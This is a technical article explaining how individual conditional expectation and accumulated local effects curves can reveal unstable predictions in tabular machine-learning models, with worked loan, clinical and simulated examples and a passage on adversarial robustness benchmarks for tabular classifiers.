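# Using accumulated local effects and individual conditional expectation plots to find unstable predictions

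## What an unstable prediction is and why curves are used to look for it

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves show how the output of a trained statistical or machine-learning model changes as one of its inputs changes. An ICE curve shows this for a single case, such as one loan applicant. An ALE curve averages the change over many cases. Analysts mostly draw these curves to explain what a model has learned, but they can also help to check whether a prediction would stay about the same if the input changed slightly.

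The models covered here take a row of a table and return a number. The row might describe a patient by age, blood pressure and a few other measurements, and the number might be the predicted risk of death within 30 days. Each column the model uses is a feature. If x is the whole row, the prediction f(x) is a function over all combinations of feature values, called the model's response surface. With one feature the surface is a line on a graph, and with two it is a landscape with slopes, plains and cliffs. With 28 features, a typical number for credit data, the surface can't be drawn, and computing it at just ten values per feature would require 10²⁸ predictions. An analyst can instead look at a slice, which varies one feature and holds the other 27 fixed, or at an average of many slices.

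The curves need an input that varies along a scale, such as age, income or a ranked credit grade. Free text has no such scale, so the curves suit models of tabular data and do not apply directly to models that take text as input. They can be used with a classifier as long as it returns a probability and not just a label.

### Two kinds of instability

Input instability is a large change in the prediction caused by a small, plausible change in the input. Decision trees can produce it because they have response surfaces made of flat steps. A tree puts each row through a series of threshold tests and returns a fixed number at the end, so the prediction jumps when an input crosses a threshold that changes the result. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so jumps that lie close together can add up to a large one.

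In an invented example, an ensemble of two trees predicts the probability of default on a loan by adding each tree's output to a starting value of 0.15. The first tree adds 0.12 if monthly income is below $3,000. The second adds 0.10 if income is below $3,020 and the applicant's debt ratio is above 0.4. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of $2,990 gets a prediction of 0.37. If an hour or two of overtime raises that income to $3,030, the prediction falls by more than half, to 0.15.

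Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) define the idea exactly in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. An ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features if there are two inputs x and x′ that agree on every other feature, lie within a distance δ of each other, and satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| > ε. The analyst has to pick δ and ε, and how distance is measured matters as much as their values. When Naik and colleagues count sensitive regions, they measure distance by how many of the ensemble's thresholds lie between the two inputs, so a $20 gap between thresholds counts the same as a $20,000 gap. Their definition also covers the entire input space, whereas the better-known property of local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one given input. Input instability falls somewhere between the two because its definition includes only plausible pairs, meaning those a real case could produce.

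Refit instability is a large change in the prediction for the same input when the model is trained again on resampled data or with another random seed. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) took 500 patients at random from a dataset of 40,830 people with heart attacks and fitted a penalised logistic regression to predict death within 30 days. They then refitted it repeatedly on bootstrap samples (500 rows drawn with replacement from the same 500). One patient's predicted risk was 0.2 in the original model but ranged from about 0 to 0.8 in the refits. With the full dataset, the range for such a patient narrowed to between 0.15 and 0.25.

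More data does not remove the instability that comes from the random seed. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each model 100 times with a fresh training sample for every run, and 100 times with the data fixed and only the seed varying. For neural networks, changing the seed alone moved individual predictions about as much as new data did. Logistic regression with a standard deterministic solver reaches the same solution whenever the data are the same. They measure the practical consequence with a flip rate, the share of pairs of refits that put a patient on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If 30 of the 100 refits put a patient above the threshold and 70 below, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.42. An even split gives about 0.51, the highest rate possible with 100 refits.

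Machine-learning researchers usually call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. One remedy is to average the predictions of several models. In the medical experiments of *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), ensembles of as few as five models, with the option to abstain, substantially reduced the disagreement.

The two kinds of instability can occur separately. A logistic regression fitted to 500 patients can give predictions that change gradually with the inputs and still assign a patient very different risks from one refit to the next, while an ensemble of trees may reproduce the same abrupt jump in its predictions at every refit. A curve drawn from one trained model can therefore reveal only input instability. The analyst can find refit instability by drawing the same curve for several refits and comparing them.

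### Steep responses that are correct

A steep change in a prediction can be correct. Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn less than $2,000 a month, and a model predicts whether the office will approve a claim. The prediction should fall from near 1 to near 0 at $2,000, and a model with a smooth decline there would be wrong about everybody close to the limit. A steep section of a curve is therefore a reason to check whether something real changes at that value, which the curve alone can't show. A step that appears at $2,000 every time the model is refitted is more likely to reflect a rule than one that moves between $1,900 and $2,300, although an error that runs through all of the data will also appear in every refit.

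Whether a swing in predicted risk matters also depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues point out that if doctors act at a threshold between 0.05 and 0.1, a patient whose predicted risk varies between 0.3 and 1 gets the same treatment whichever refit they use.

### What average accuracy leaves open

A test set measures a model only at the rows it contains. It does not normally include the same applicant with $40 more income, so a model can score well on every row even if its predictions change sharply close to many of them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the accuracy of five neural-network designs for tabular data before and after an adversarial search, which looks for permitted changes to each input that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The changes were limited in size and had to respect the known relations between features. The table gives accuracy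 in per cent under ordinary training for a credit-scoring dataset and a botnet-traffic dataset.

| Design | Credit, original inputs | Credit, after search | Botnet, original inputs | Botnet, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 94.1 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 96.0 | 0.0 |

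On the credit data, the five designs are within about three points of each other in accuracy before the search and more than fifty points apart after it. The design that was least accurate before the search loses the least accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of search on two newer models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are large pre-trained models that predict from example rows supplied alongside the new case. On the credit data, TabPFNv2 still correctly classified 8.5% of the rows that the search tried to flip, and TabICL 10.2%.

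How severe the results are depends on which features the search may change. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) allowed changes only to features that a loan applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as stated income and the purpose of the loan. Their three models started with an AUC between 0.903 and 0.906, which fell to between roughly 0.86 and 0.88 under attack. (AUC, which medical statisticians call the c-statistic, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) That is a moderate loss, but it can't be compared directly with the earlier results, which measured accuracy. The gradient-based attacks with a fixed budget could also move a feature by a tenth of its range, and incomes in the raw data ran up to $8.7 million before outliers were removed, so we cannot tell from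 these experiments how often a $40 change would flip a decision. They do show that a model's accuracy on unchanged rows is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

Averages hide refit instability for a different reason, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example with 500 patients, where one person's predicted risk ranged from about 0 to 0.8, 95% of the refits had a c-statistic between 0.77 and 0.82. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) distinguishes four levels at which predictions can be stable: the overall mean, the distribution, subgroups and individuals. In its simulation of 1,000 models, each trained on its own sample of 100 people, the mean predicted risk stayed between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models, while a single person with a true risk of about 0.5 received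 predictions from 0.14 to 0.85. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures disagreement between models that have similar accuracy but differ in the randomness of their training. Ambiguity, the share of cases for which at least one of the models gives a conflicting prediction, reached about 50%.

### Partial dependence and its two weaknesses

If accuracy cannot show whether predictions are unstable, the ideal check would be to inspect the whole response surface. This is possible in principle for tree ensembles, but Naik and colleagues cite a proof that even deciding whether one sensitive pair exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Curves need much less computation. Testing 50 values of one feature on 500 rows takes 25,000 predictions, and the procedure is the same for any type of model.

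The oldest of the curves in this family is partial dependence (PD), which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced together with a method for building tree ensembles. To find the partial dependence at an income of $3,000, the analyst sets income to $3,000 in every row of the data, leaves all the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a range of incomes gives the curve. For feature j and value v, with n rows,

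$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

where $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for row i without feature j.

The average is a fair summary if the feature has the same effect on everyone's prediction, but often it doesn't. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the invented ensemble above, the move from $2,990 to $3,030 lowers the prediction by 0.22 for applicants with a high debt ratio and by 0.12 for the rest. If half of the applicants belong to each group, the PD curve drops by 0.17, although no applicant's prediction drops by that amount.

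A PD curve is more misleading when the effects it averages have opposite signs. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) simulated 1,000 rows with three features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. For each unit increase in X₂, the outcome falls by 5 when X₃ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. They fitted a tree ensemble to this data, and its PD curve for X₂ was almost flat because the two slopes cancel.

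Anyone looking for instability should worry even more about X₃. Leaving aside noise and the small contribution of X₁, the outcome jumps from −4 to +4 as X₃ crosses zero if X₂ is 0.8, and drops from +4 to −4 if X₂ is −0.8. Averaged over all values of X₂, it is zero on both sides. A cliff eight units high leaves no trace in the average curve of the very feature that triggers it. (The cliff is part of the simulated process, so a good model should reproduce it; an unjustified one would vanish from the curve in the same way.)

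Correlated features, which tend to rise and fall together, cause a separate problem. For example, homes with more bedrooms usually have more floor area, so setting bedrooms to six in every row can produce a six-bedroom flat of 35 square metres. Such a row lies in an off-data region, a combination of feature values far from anything in the training data, where the data has not constrained the response surface. Apley (2016) illustrates this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* with 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁. Computing the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3 requires pairing 0.3 with every x₂ in the data, including values close to 1, and most of those pairs lie far from the points.

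ICE curves and ALE curves each address one of these weaknesses. Goldstein and colleagues noted that Friedman had recommended the average only where a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. They drew a separate curve for every row instead, which shows the heterogeneity (the spread of effects across rows). Apley still used an average, but at each value of the feature, an ALE curve uses only rows that already lie near that value and averages small changes in their predictions. Averaging the predictions themselves over the nearby rows would also stay close to the data, but it would attribute the effect of floor area to bedrooms.

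ICE and ALE curves work better as a pair, although each does little to fix the other's problem. An ICE curve still carries one row across the whole range of a feature, often into regions with little or no data, and an ALE curve is still an average in which opposite effects can cancel. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in engineering, where analysts start with a view of the whole system and then use curves for single cases to examine anomalies and critical failures.

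## Individual conditional expectation curves: one case at a time

To draw an ICE curve for row i and feature j, an analyst does the following:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, v₁ < v₂ < … < v_K.
2. Copy the row K times, write one grid value into feature j of each copy, and leave every other feature alone.
3. Run the model on the copies.
4. Plot the K predictions against the grid values, join them with a line, and put a dot at the feature value the row actually has.

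In the notation used above for partial dependence, the curve is

$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(v) = f(v,\, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

An ICE plot shows the curves of many rows on the same axes. The average of these curves is the PD curve, so the two plots need the same predictions. With 500 rows, 50 grid values and 28 features, that is 700,000 predictions. Some software, including the R package that *midr* (2025) describes, calls one row's curve a ceteris paribus (Latin for "other things being equal") curve.

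In the invented loan example, the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 has an income curve with two steps. The curve is at 0.37 below $3,000, 0.25 from there to $3,020, and 0.15 above that. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3 has a single step, from 0.27 to 0.15 at $3,000. An applicant's own income doesn't affect the shape of the curve, because the grid values replace it. It only sets the position of the dot. Someone with a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of $9,000 has the same curve as the first applicant, but the dot is about $6,000 away from the steps, so no small change in income would reach them. Input instability depends on both the size of a step and its distance from the dot.

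Goldstein and colleagues mostly plotted one feature for many rows, but they also suggested plotting every feature for one new case. That suits checking a single decision, and with 28 features and 50 grid values per feature, it takes only 1,400 predictions.

### Centred and derivative curves

Curves that start at very different levels are hard to compare. Centring removes the levels by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point v*:

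$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(v) - \mathrm{ICE}_i(v^*)$$

The reference point is usually the lowest or highest observed value of the feature. After centring at the lowest income, both loan curves start at zero; one ends at −0.22 and the other at −0.12. However, a centred plot no longer shows whether a step takes an applicant across a decision threshold.

Goldstein and colleagues illustrate centring with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts the median home price in census tracts around Boston. The PD curve for the average age of the homes is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. When the individual curves are all set to zero at the lowest age, some rise and others fall, and by the highest age they differ by as much as 14% of the range of the outcome. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggests an explanation, because predicted prices tend to rise with age in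 tracts where homes have many rooms and to fall in the rest. The 14% accumulates over the whole range of ages and would be the same whether the predictions moved gradually or all at once, so it is evidence of heterogeneity but little evidence of instability.

The derivative version plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. A panel underneath shows the standard deviation of the slopes across rows at each grid value. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all rows have the same slope at each value and the standard deviation is zero. In the Boston data, every tract's slope is close to zero below an age of about 60, and above that some slopes are positive and some are negative.

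Software usually smooths the curves before it computes slopes, which makes jumps harder to find. *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox* (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2026), the manual for the R package *ICEbox*, describes a new default that fits a quadratic curve to the points in a moving window and takes the slope of the fit. The release notes list this as a speed-up, which addresses a complaint in the textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* that derivative plots take so long to compute that they are impractical. However, the default window covers 30% of the grid. On an evenly spaced grid, a jump of height J then shows up as a slope that peaks at about 1.5J divided by the width of the window, no matter how fine the grid is. For a jump of 8 in a feature that runs from −1 to 1, the slope would peak at about 20, in a hump covering nearly a third of the axis.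 It is safer to look for jumps in the raw differences between neighbouring grid points, or at least to set a much narrower window.

### A cliff that the average hides

The simulated function from the previous section shows what the individual curves add. The full process is

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\cdot\mathbf{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The numbers below come from this true function without its noise.

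In the ICE plot for X₂, a row with a negative X₃ has the curve 0.2x₁ − 5v, and any other row has 0.2x₁ + 5v. The plot therefore shows two bundles of parallel straight lines that cross in the middle. Their average is flat only because about half of the rows belong to each bundle. If 70% of the rows had X₃ ≥ 0, the average would have a slope of +2, which is not the slope of any row either. Although the two bundles slope in opposite directions, none of the curves is unstable in any troubling way. Moving X₂ by 0.02 changes the outcome by 0.1, on a scale that runs from about −5 to 5.

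The curves for X₃ show the jumps that the PD curve averages out. Each curve is flat except at zero, where it jumps by 10x₂. The jump is 8 for a row with X₂ = 0.8 but only 0.5 for a row with X₂ = 0.05, and the average absolute jump is 5. If a row has X₂ = 0.8 and X₃ = −0.01, increasing X₃ by 0.01 raises the prediction by 8.

The cliff is less sharp in the plots that Goldstein and colleagues drew from their fitted tree ensemble. The slopes vary strongly where the predictor is between about −0.025 and 0.025, and their standard deviation peaks near zero. Only about 25 of the 1,000 simulated rows would fall in this interval, so the model has little data for locating the boundary, and different trees can have slightly different thresholds. Smoothing may also account for some of the width.

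### Measuring a single curve

Looking at every plot is impractical with thousands of rows and dozens of features, so it helps to reduce each curve to three useful numbers. In what follows, g(v) is the curve and v₁ to v_K are the grid points.

- **Range:** the highest value of the curve minus the lowest.
- **Total variation:** the sum of all the steps, ignoring their direction, $\sum_k |g(v_{k+1}) - g(v_k)|$.
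- **Largest step divided by grid spacing:** $\max_k |g(v_{k+1}) - g(v_k)| / (v_{k+1} - v_k)$.

The table gives the curves' values on a grid from −1 to 1 with a spacing of 0.02. The third curve is an invented zigzag that alternately rises and falls by 1 in ten moves, each 0.2 wide.

| Curve | Range | Total variation | Largest step ÷ spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂, any row | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| X₃, row with X₂ = 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 400 |
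| Zigzag | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The X₂ curve would look the most worrying of the three if we judged by range alone. Total variation equals the range when a curve only rises or only falls, so a large gap between the two, as in the zigzag, means the prediction keeps reversing direction. This can be a sign of overfitting. Only the measure in the last column identifies the cliff.

Most published measures of a single curve are closer to the first column. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard deviation of the values along each curve and combines these across rows into a sensitivity measure. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* uses the average distance between the curve and the row's actual prediction. Neither measure depends on the order of the points, so shuffling them along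 the axis would turn a gentle slope into a series of sharp jumps without changing either measure.

In the chapter's example, a feature's importance also depends on the grid. For Henry, a 47-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic, the number of siblings and spouses aboard ranks second in importance among seven features if each distinct value counts equally. It is less important if each value is weighted by how often it occurs, because most passengers travelled with no siblings or spouse.

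*Bringing a Ruler Into the Black Box* (Yeh and Ngo, 2021) proposes the measure closest to the last column. Yeh and Ngo divide each step by the grid spacing, as above, but take the average instead of the maximum and multiply it by the feature's standard deviation. On an even grid, the average is the total variation divided by the width of the grid, so the X₃ curve with its jump of 8 scores 4 before the final scaling. A straight line that climbs by 8 from one end to the other gets the same score, but Yeh and Ngo's separate measure of non-linearity, the standard deviation of the slopes along a curve, is about 40 for the jump and zero for the line.

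Dividing by the spacing can also produce false alarms. Yeh and Ngo trained a random forest on 858 patients' records to predict cervical cancer biopsy results. They scaled the scores to add up to 100 across all features. A feature recording one rare infection scored 9.8, although its share of the forest's own importance measure was 0.1. They attribute this to rows where missing values had been replaced with the average. Nearly all the recorded values are 0, so the average, which no real patient can have as a value, must lie just above 0. Dividing by such a small gap makes even a modest step look very large.

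### Telling a jump from a steep slope

On a grid, a jump looks like a steep line between two neighbouring points. Halving the spacing and recomputing the largest step divided by the spacing shows whether the curve has a jump or a steep but smooth slope. At a jump, the step stays the same size, so the measure doubles. On a smooth slope, the step shrinks with the spacing, and the measure approaches the curve's steepest slope.

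The next table compares the X₃ curve for X₂ = 0.8 with a smooth S-shaped curve, 8/(1 + e^(−20v)) − 4. The smooth curve also rises from −4 to 4, with nearly all of the rise between v = −0.2 and v = 0.2.

| Grid spacing | Jump of 8 | Smooth rise of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 19.3 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 37.0 |
| 0.025 | 320 | 39.2 |
| 0.0125 | 640 | 39.8 |

One halving is not enough, because the measure for the smooth curve rises by more than half between the first two rows and clearly levels off only after a few more halvings.

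Two jumps close together can cause the opposite mistake, because they can look like a smooth slope. For the loan applicant with the high debt ratio, the prediction falls by 0.22 between $2,900 and $3,100, or 0.0011 per dollar. A new grid point at $3,000 splits this into steps of 0.12 and 0.10, so the measure only rises to 0.0012, as it might on a smooth slope. The next halving doubles it to 0.0024. Only the interval with the largest step needs refining each time. Adding its midpoint takes one prediction per halving, and eight halvings narrow a $200 interval to less than a dollar.

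The jump test is less useful for judging how serious the problem is. Every sloping curve from a tree ensemble consists of steps, so the measure eventually doubles with each halving, even if the steps are tiny. A neural network may have no jumps and still change its prediction just as much over $40. The largest change in the prediction within a plausible distance δ of the dot is a better measure of severity. The jump test helps locate the change, so the analyst can compare that location with real rules such as the $2,000 benefit limit in the earlier example. Halving also makes no sense for a feature such as number of children, where the smallest possible change is 1.

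### Parallel curves can share a cliff

If a feature does not interact with the others, the model has the form g(x_j) + h(the other features), and its ICE curves for that feature are parallel. Predictions can still be unstable when the curves are parallel. Suppose the loan model contained only its first tree, which adds 0.12 to the prediction for anyone who earns less than $3,000. Every applicant who earns slightly less than $3,000 would have an unstable prediction, because all the curves would drop by 0.12 at that income. But the curves would coincide after centring, so the panel with the standard deviation of the slopes would show zero everywhere. Yeh and Ngo's measure of heterogeneity, which is also based on that standard deviation, would be zero too.

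The standard deviation panel therefore helps identify interactions, and an analyst looking for instability should add a second panel showing the largest absolute slope at each grid value. In this example, the PD curve would also show the full cliff because no opposite effects cancel it.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that curves may diverge because of noise or overfitting and not a real difference between cases. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this. They fit a model without the interaction, use it to generate 19 artificial datasets, train the original type of model on each, and hide the real ICE plot among the 19 resulting plots. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level. The real plot stood out for the effect of treatment in a depression trial with 156 patients, but for the effect of pH on wine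 ratings it was easy to confuse with another plot. The test is of limited use for checking instability, because the fitted model makes the predictions, and a sharp jump it learned from noise affects people as much as a real one.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Curves can also differ in shape when there is no interaction on the scale the model works with. Logistic regression adds up the effects of its features in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then converts the total into a probability p, which is a nonlinear step. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.05 only to 0.125. A feature can therefore have the same effect on two patients' log-odds but give one of them a much steeper probability curve.

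Log-odds are the right scale for checking whether such a model contains an interaction, and ICEbox can plot them directly. The consequences of a change are better judged in probabilities, since decisions usually depend on them. A jump of 2 in log-odds looks large on a plot, but it raises a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.007.

Some differences between curves can't be due to the scale. Converting log-odds to probability never changes the direction of a curve, so if one curve rises where another falls, the model contains an interaction on both scales. The textbook chapter on ICE has a less obvious example, a random forest that predicts cervical cancer. For most women the predicted probability rises from an age of about 50, but for some of those with a prediction above 0.4 it barely changes at higher ages. If age had the same effect on everybody's log-odds, predictions in the middle of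 the scale should change more than those near zero. The flat curves therefore point to an interaction, unless those women's predictions are already close to 1.

### Choosing rows and grid points

A plot with thousands of lines is unreadable, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. The usual remedies are to make the lines transparent and plot fewer rows. The R function *ice* uses at most 100 rows by default. According to *SpICE* (2023), the software h2o draws just ten curves, chosen at the deciles of the observed outcome. The paper considers this too few and prefers a stratified sample with transparent lines.

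Sampling is a bigger problem when searching for instability than in an ordinary explanation, because the unstable rows may be rare. If 1% of rows have a cliff, a random sample of 100 misses all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of ten misses them 90% of the time. Yeh and Ngo also warn that plotting a subset can hide outliers. It is better to compute the measures for every row, then plot the rows with the largest steps near their dots and a few random rows for comparison.

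If computing every curve takes too much computation time, the sample of cases should vary in the features that shape the curves. ICEbox spreads its sample evenly over the quantiles of the feature on the horizontal axis, and Yeh and Ngo do something similar. This spreads the dots along that axis, but the shape of a curve depends only on the other features. For the loan model, a sample stratified by debt ratio would be more likely to include both kinds of staircase.

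The grid can also hide instability. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) lists the common choices as evenly spaced values, random values and quantiles of the data. Quantiles give a fine grid where rows are dense and a coarse one in the tails. The default in *ice* is 49 evenly spaced points between the 1st and 99th percentiles. If that range covers $9,600 of income, the points are $200 apart. The loan model's two cliffs then merge into one slope, and a narrow spike between two points would not appear.

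For tree ensembles, a grid of all the distinct training values normally puts at least one point on each side of every threshold, because the thresholds lie between values that occur in the training data. With 1,000 rows, this can require a million predictions for one feature. It takes less computation to read the thresholds from the trees and test a value on either side of each. Neither approach helps with numbered categories. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* reports a sharp rise in one patient's predicted risk between chest pain types 3 and 4, but there are no types in between, and a change of type is not a small change just because the numbers are adjacent.

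Even when every row is plotted on a perfect grid, an ICE curve can extend into regions without data. It also varies only one feature, so it can miss changes in the prediction that occur only when two features change together. For example, if a model predicts x₁ × x₂ and a row has zero for both, its two ICE curves are flat, but raising both features to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1.

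## Accumulated local effects: the average change near the data

An ALE curve mostly stays out of regions without data because it moves each row only a short way, from one edge of a bin to the other. For a feature j, Apley computes the curve like this:

1. Divide the feature's range into K bins with edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. Quantiles of the data make good edges, since they put about the same number of rows in every bin.
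2. Make two copies of each row. In one, set feature j to the lower edge of the row's own bin, and in the other to the upper edge. Leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge one. The difference is the row's local effect.
4. Average the local effects within each bin to get the bin's ALE step.
5. Add up the ALE steps from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over all rows is zero.

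If bin k contains n_k rows and k(x) is the bin that contains x, the curve before the final shift is

$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \left[ f(z_k,\, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1},\, x_{i,\setminus j}) \right]$$

Suppose 100 people apply for the loan in the invented example. Thirty of them earn less than $2,900, ten earn between $2,900 and $3,100, and sixty earn more. A bin with edges at $2,900 and $3,100 contains both of the model's income thresholds. Four of the ten applicants in the bin have a debt ratio above 0.4 and a local effect of −0.22. The other six have a local effect of −0.12, so the ALE step, which is the average over all ten, is −0.16. The step in every other bin is zero. After centring, the curve is at 0.112 to the left of the bin and at −0.048 to the right.

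The drop of 0.17 in the model's PD curve depends on the mix of applicants in the whole dataset, while the ALE step depends only on the mix near $3,000. The ALE step is more relevant to input instability, since a small change in income can move an applicant across the cliff only if they already earn about $3,000.

For a model with smooth predictions, Apley also gives a continuous definition:

$$g_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathrm{E}\!\left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z,\, X_{\setminus j}) \;\middle|\; X_j = z \right] dz$$

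The partial derivative is the slope of the prediction along feature j. The formula averages this slope over the cases where the feature equals z, then adds up the averages from the lowest value to x. Subtracting the mean of g_j centres the curve.

A tree ensemble has a slope of zero almost everywhere and no slope at its thresholds, so this formula can't describe it. For such models, Apley defines the curve as the limit of the binned sum as the bins become narrower. If there are finitely many jumps, and under some further mild conditions, this limit is the integral of the average slope plus the sum of the average jumps at the thresholds passed. For the loan model, the curve would fall by 0.12 at $3,000, and at $3,020 by 0.10 times the share of applicants at that income who have a high debt ratio.

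### Why the effects of correlated features cancel

Apley uses the function f = x₁ + x₂², where x₂ is always close to x₁, to explain the use of differences. Averaging the predictions of the rows near each value of x₁ would give about 0.39 at x₁ = 0.3 and 1.44 at x₁ = 0.8. The rise of 1.05 is more than twice the 0.5 that x₁ contributes, because x₂ has also risen.

Local effects do not have this problem. For any row i in bin k,

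$$(z_k + x_{i2}^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_{i2}^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

Both predictions use the row's own value of x₂, so x₂² cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The ALE steps between 0.3 and 0.8 add up to 0.5, the correct total. Statisticians use the same kind of paired difference to compare a patient before and after a treatment, which removes whatever stays constant about that patient.

The cancellation works in any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The ALE curve then matches the feature's own effect up to a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. In theory this is also true of PD curves, but they depend on predictions away from the data, which were badly wrong in Apley's simulations with correlated features.

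However, the curve joins changes measured on different rows. In the housing example, the ALE steps for one and two bedrooms come from small flats, and those for five and six come from large houses. Apley warns against reading the curve as showing what would happen to one row as the feature moved across its whole range, even in a model without interactions. This limitation matters little in a search for input instability, which concerns small changes to a row.

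### Two predictions per row

An ALE curve needs 2n predictions for n rows, and a PD curve with K grid points needs Kn. With 500 rows, 50 grid points and 28 features, ALE needs 28,000 predictions and PD needs 700,000. Narrower bins don't increase the number of ALE predictions, but they leave fewer rows in each bin to average over.

Apley timed both methods on a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 17,393 hours of data. With K = 100, each PD curve took about five seconds on a laptop and each ALE curve took less than one.

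The extra predictions for PD curves also supply the ICE curves, while the ALE calculation gives only one local effect per row and feature. These local effects are still worth keeping, because sorting them by size quickly finds rows close to a cliff. Sorting will miss some of these rows, since a row's local effect covers only its own bin. For example, an applicant who earns $2,990, in a bin that ends at $2,995, has a local effect of zero even though the cliff is $10 away. Widening each row's interval to include the neighbouring bins would catch this applicant and still take only two predictions per row.

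### Steep bins and tall curves

An ALE curve's height is a running total, so a long, gentle slope can make the curve tall even when no predictions are unstable. Input instability is more likely where the ALE step is large relative to the width of its bin. The next table shows three bins from an invented income curve.

| Bin | Width | ALE step | ALE step per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to $2,400 | $400 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
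| $2,900 to $3,100 | $200 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| $9,000 to $25,000 | $16,000 | −0.20 | −0.00125 |

The curve falls furthest in the last bin, but the middle bin is much narrower and 64 times as steep. Quantile bins for income often differ this much in width because few people have very high incomes. A plot of each bin's ALE step divided by its width, without accumulation, shows steep bins more directly than the usual curve.

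The division assumes that the change is spread evenly across the bin, which may be wrong. The drop of 0.20 between $9,000 and $25,000 could happen all at once at $12,000. A low value in a wide bin is therefore weak evidence of stability, and it makes sense to split any wide bin that has a large ALE step. Predictions can also change inside a bin whose ALE step is zero. If every applicant's prediction rose by 0.3 at $2,950 and fell back at $3,050, the predictions at $2,900 and $3,100 would be equal and all the local effects would be zero.

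### Opposite effects in the same bin

Cancellation between rows is harder to fix. Suppose a bin holds four rows with local effects of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The ALE step is zero, so the curve is flat across the bin, although all four predictions change by 1. Narrower bins do not help if rows with positive and negative effects both occur throughout the range.

The standard deviation of the local effects measures how much they vary between rows, which the average doesn't show. For these four rows it is 1, or 1.15 in software that divides by n − 1 instead of n. However, as with ICE curves, the standard deviation is zero when all rows share the same cliff. The root mean square (RMS) of the local effects combines the ALE step and the standard deviation, and equals the square root of the sum of their squares.

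| Local effects in the bin | ALE step | Standard deviation | RMS | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, +2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 2 |

The RMS is the same in all three bins, so it can't be used to distinguish a moderate effect on every row from a large effect on one. Finding instability also requires the largest absolute effect. In a bin of 100 rows, if one prediction jumps by 1 and the others don't change, the ALE step is 0.01 and the standard deviation is only 0.1.

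In the simulated function from Goldstein and colleagues, the jumps at X₃ = 0 cancel in this way, so the ALE curve for X₃ is as flat as the PD curve. But the local effects in a bin that contains zero range from −10 to 10, with a standard deviation of about 5.8.

### Correlation can bend the curve of a product

When features are both correlated and interact, the ALE curve depends on the data as well as the model. Take f = x₁x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is ρ. The slope of f along x₁ is x₂. Among cases with x₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz, so the uncentred curve is

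$$g_1(x_1) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} \rho z \, dz = \frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1^2 - x_{\min}^2\right)$$

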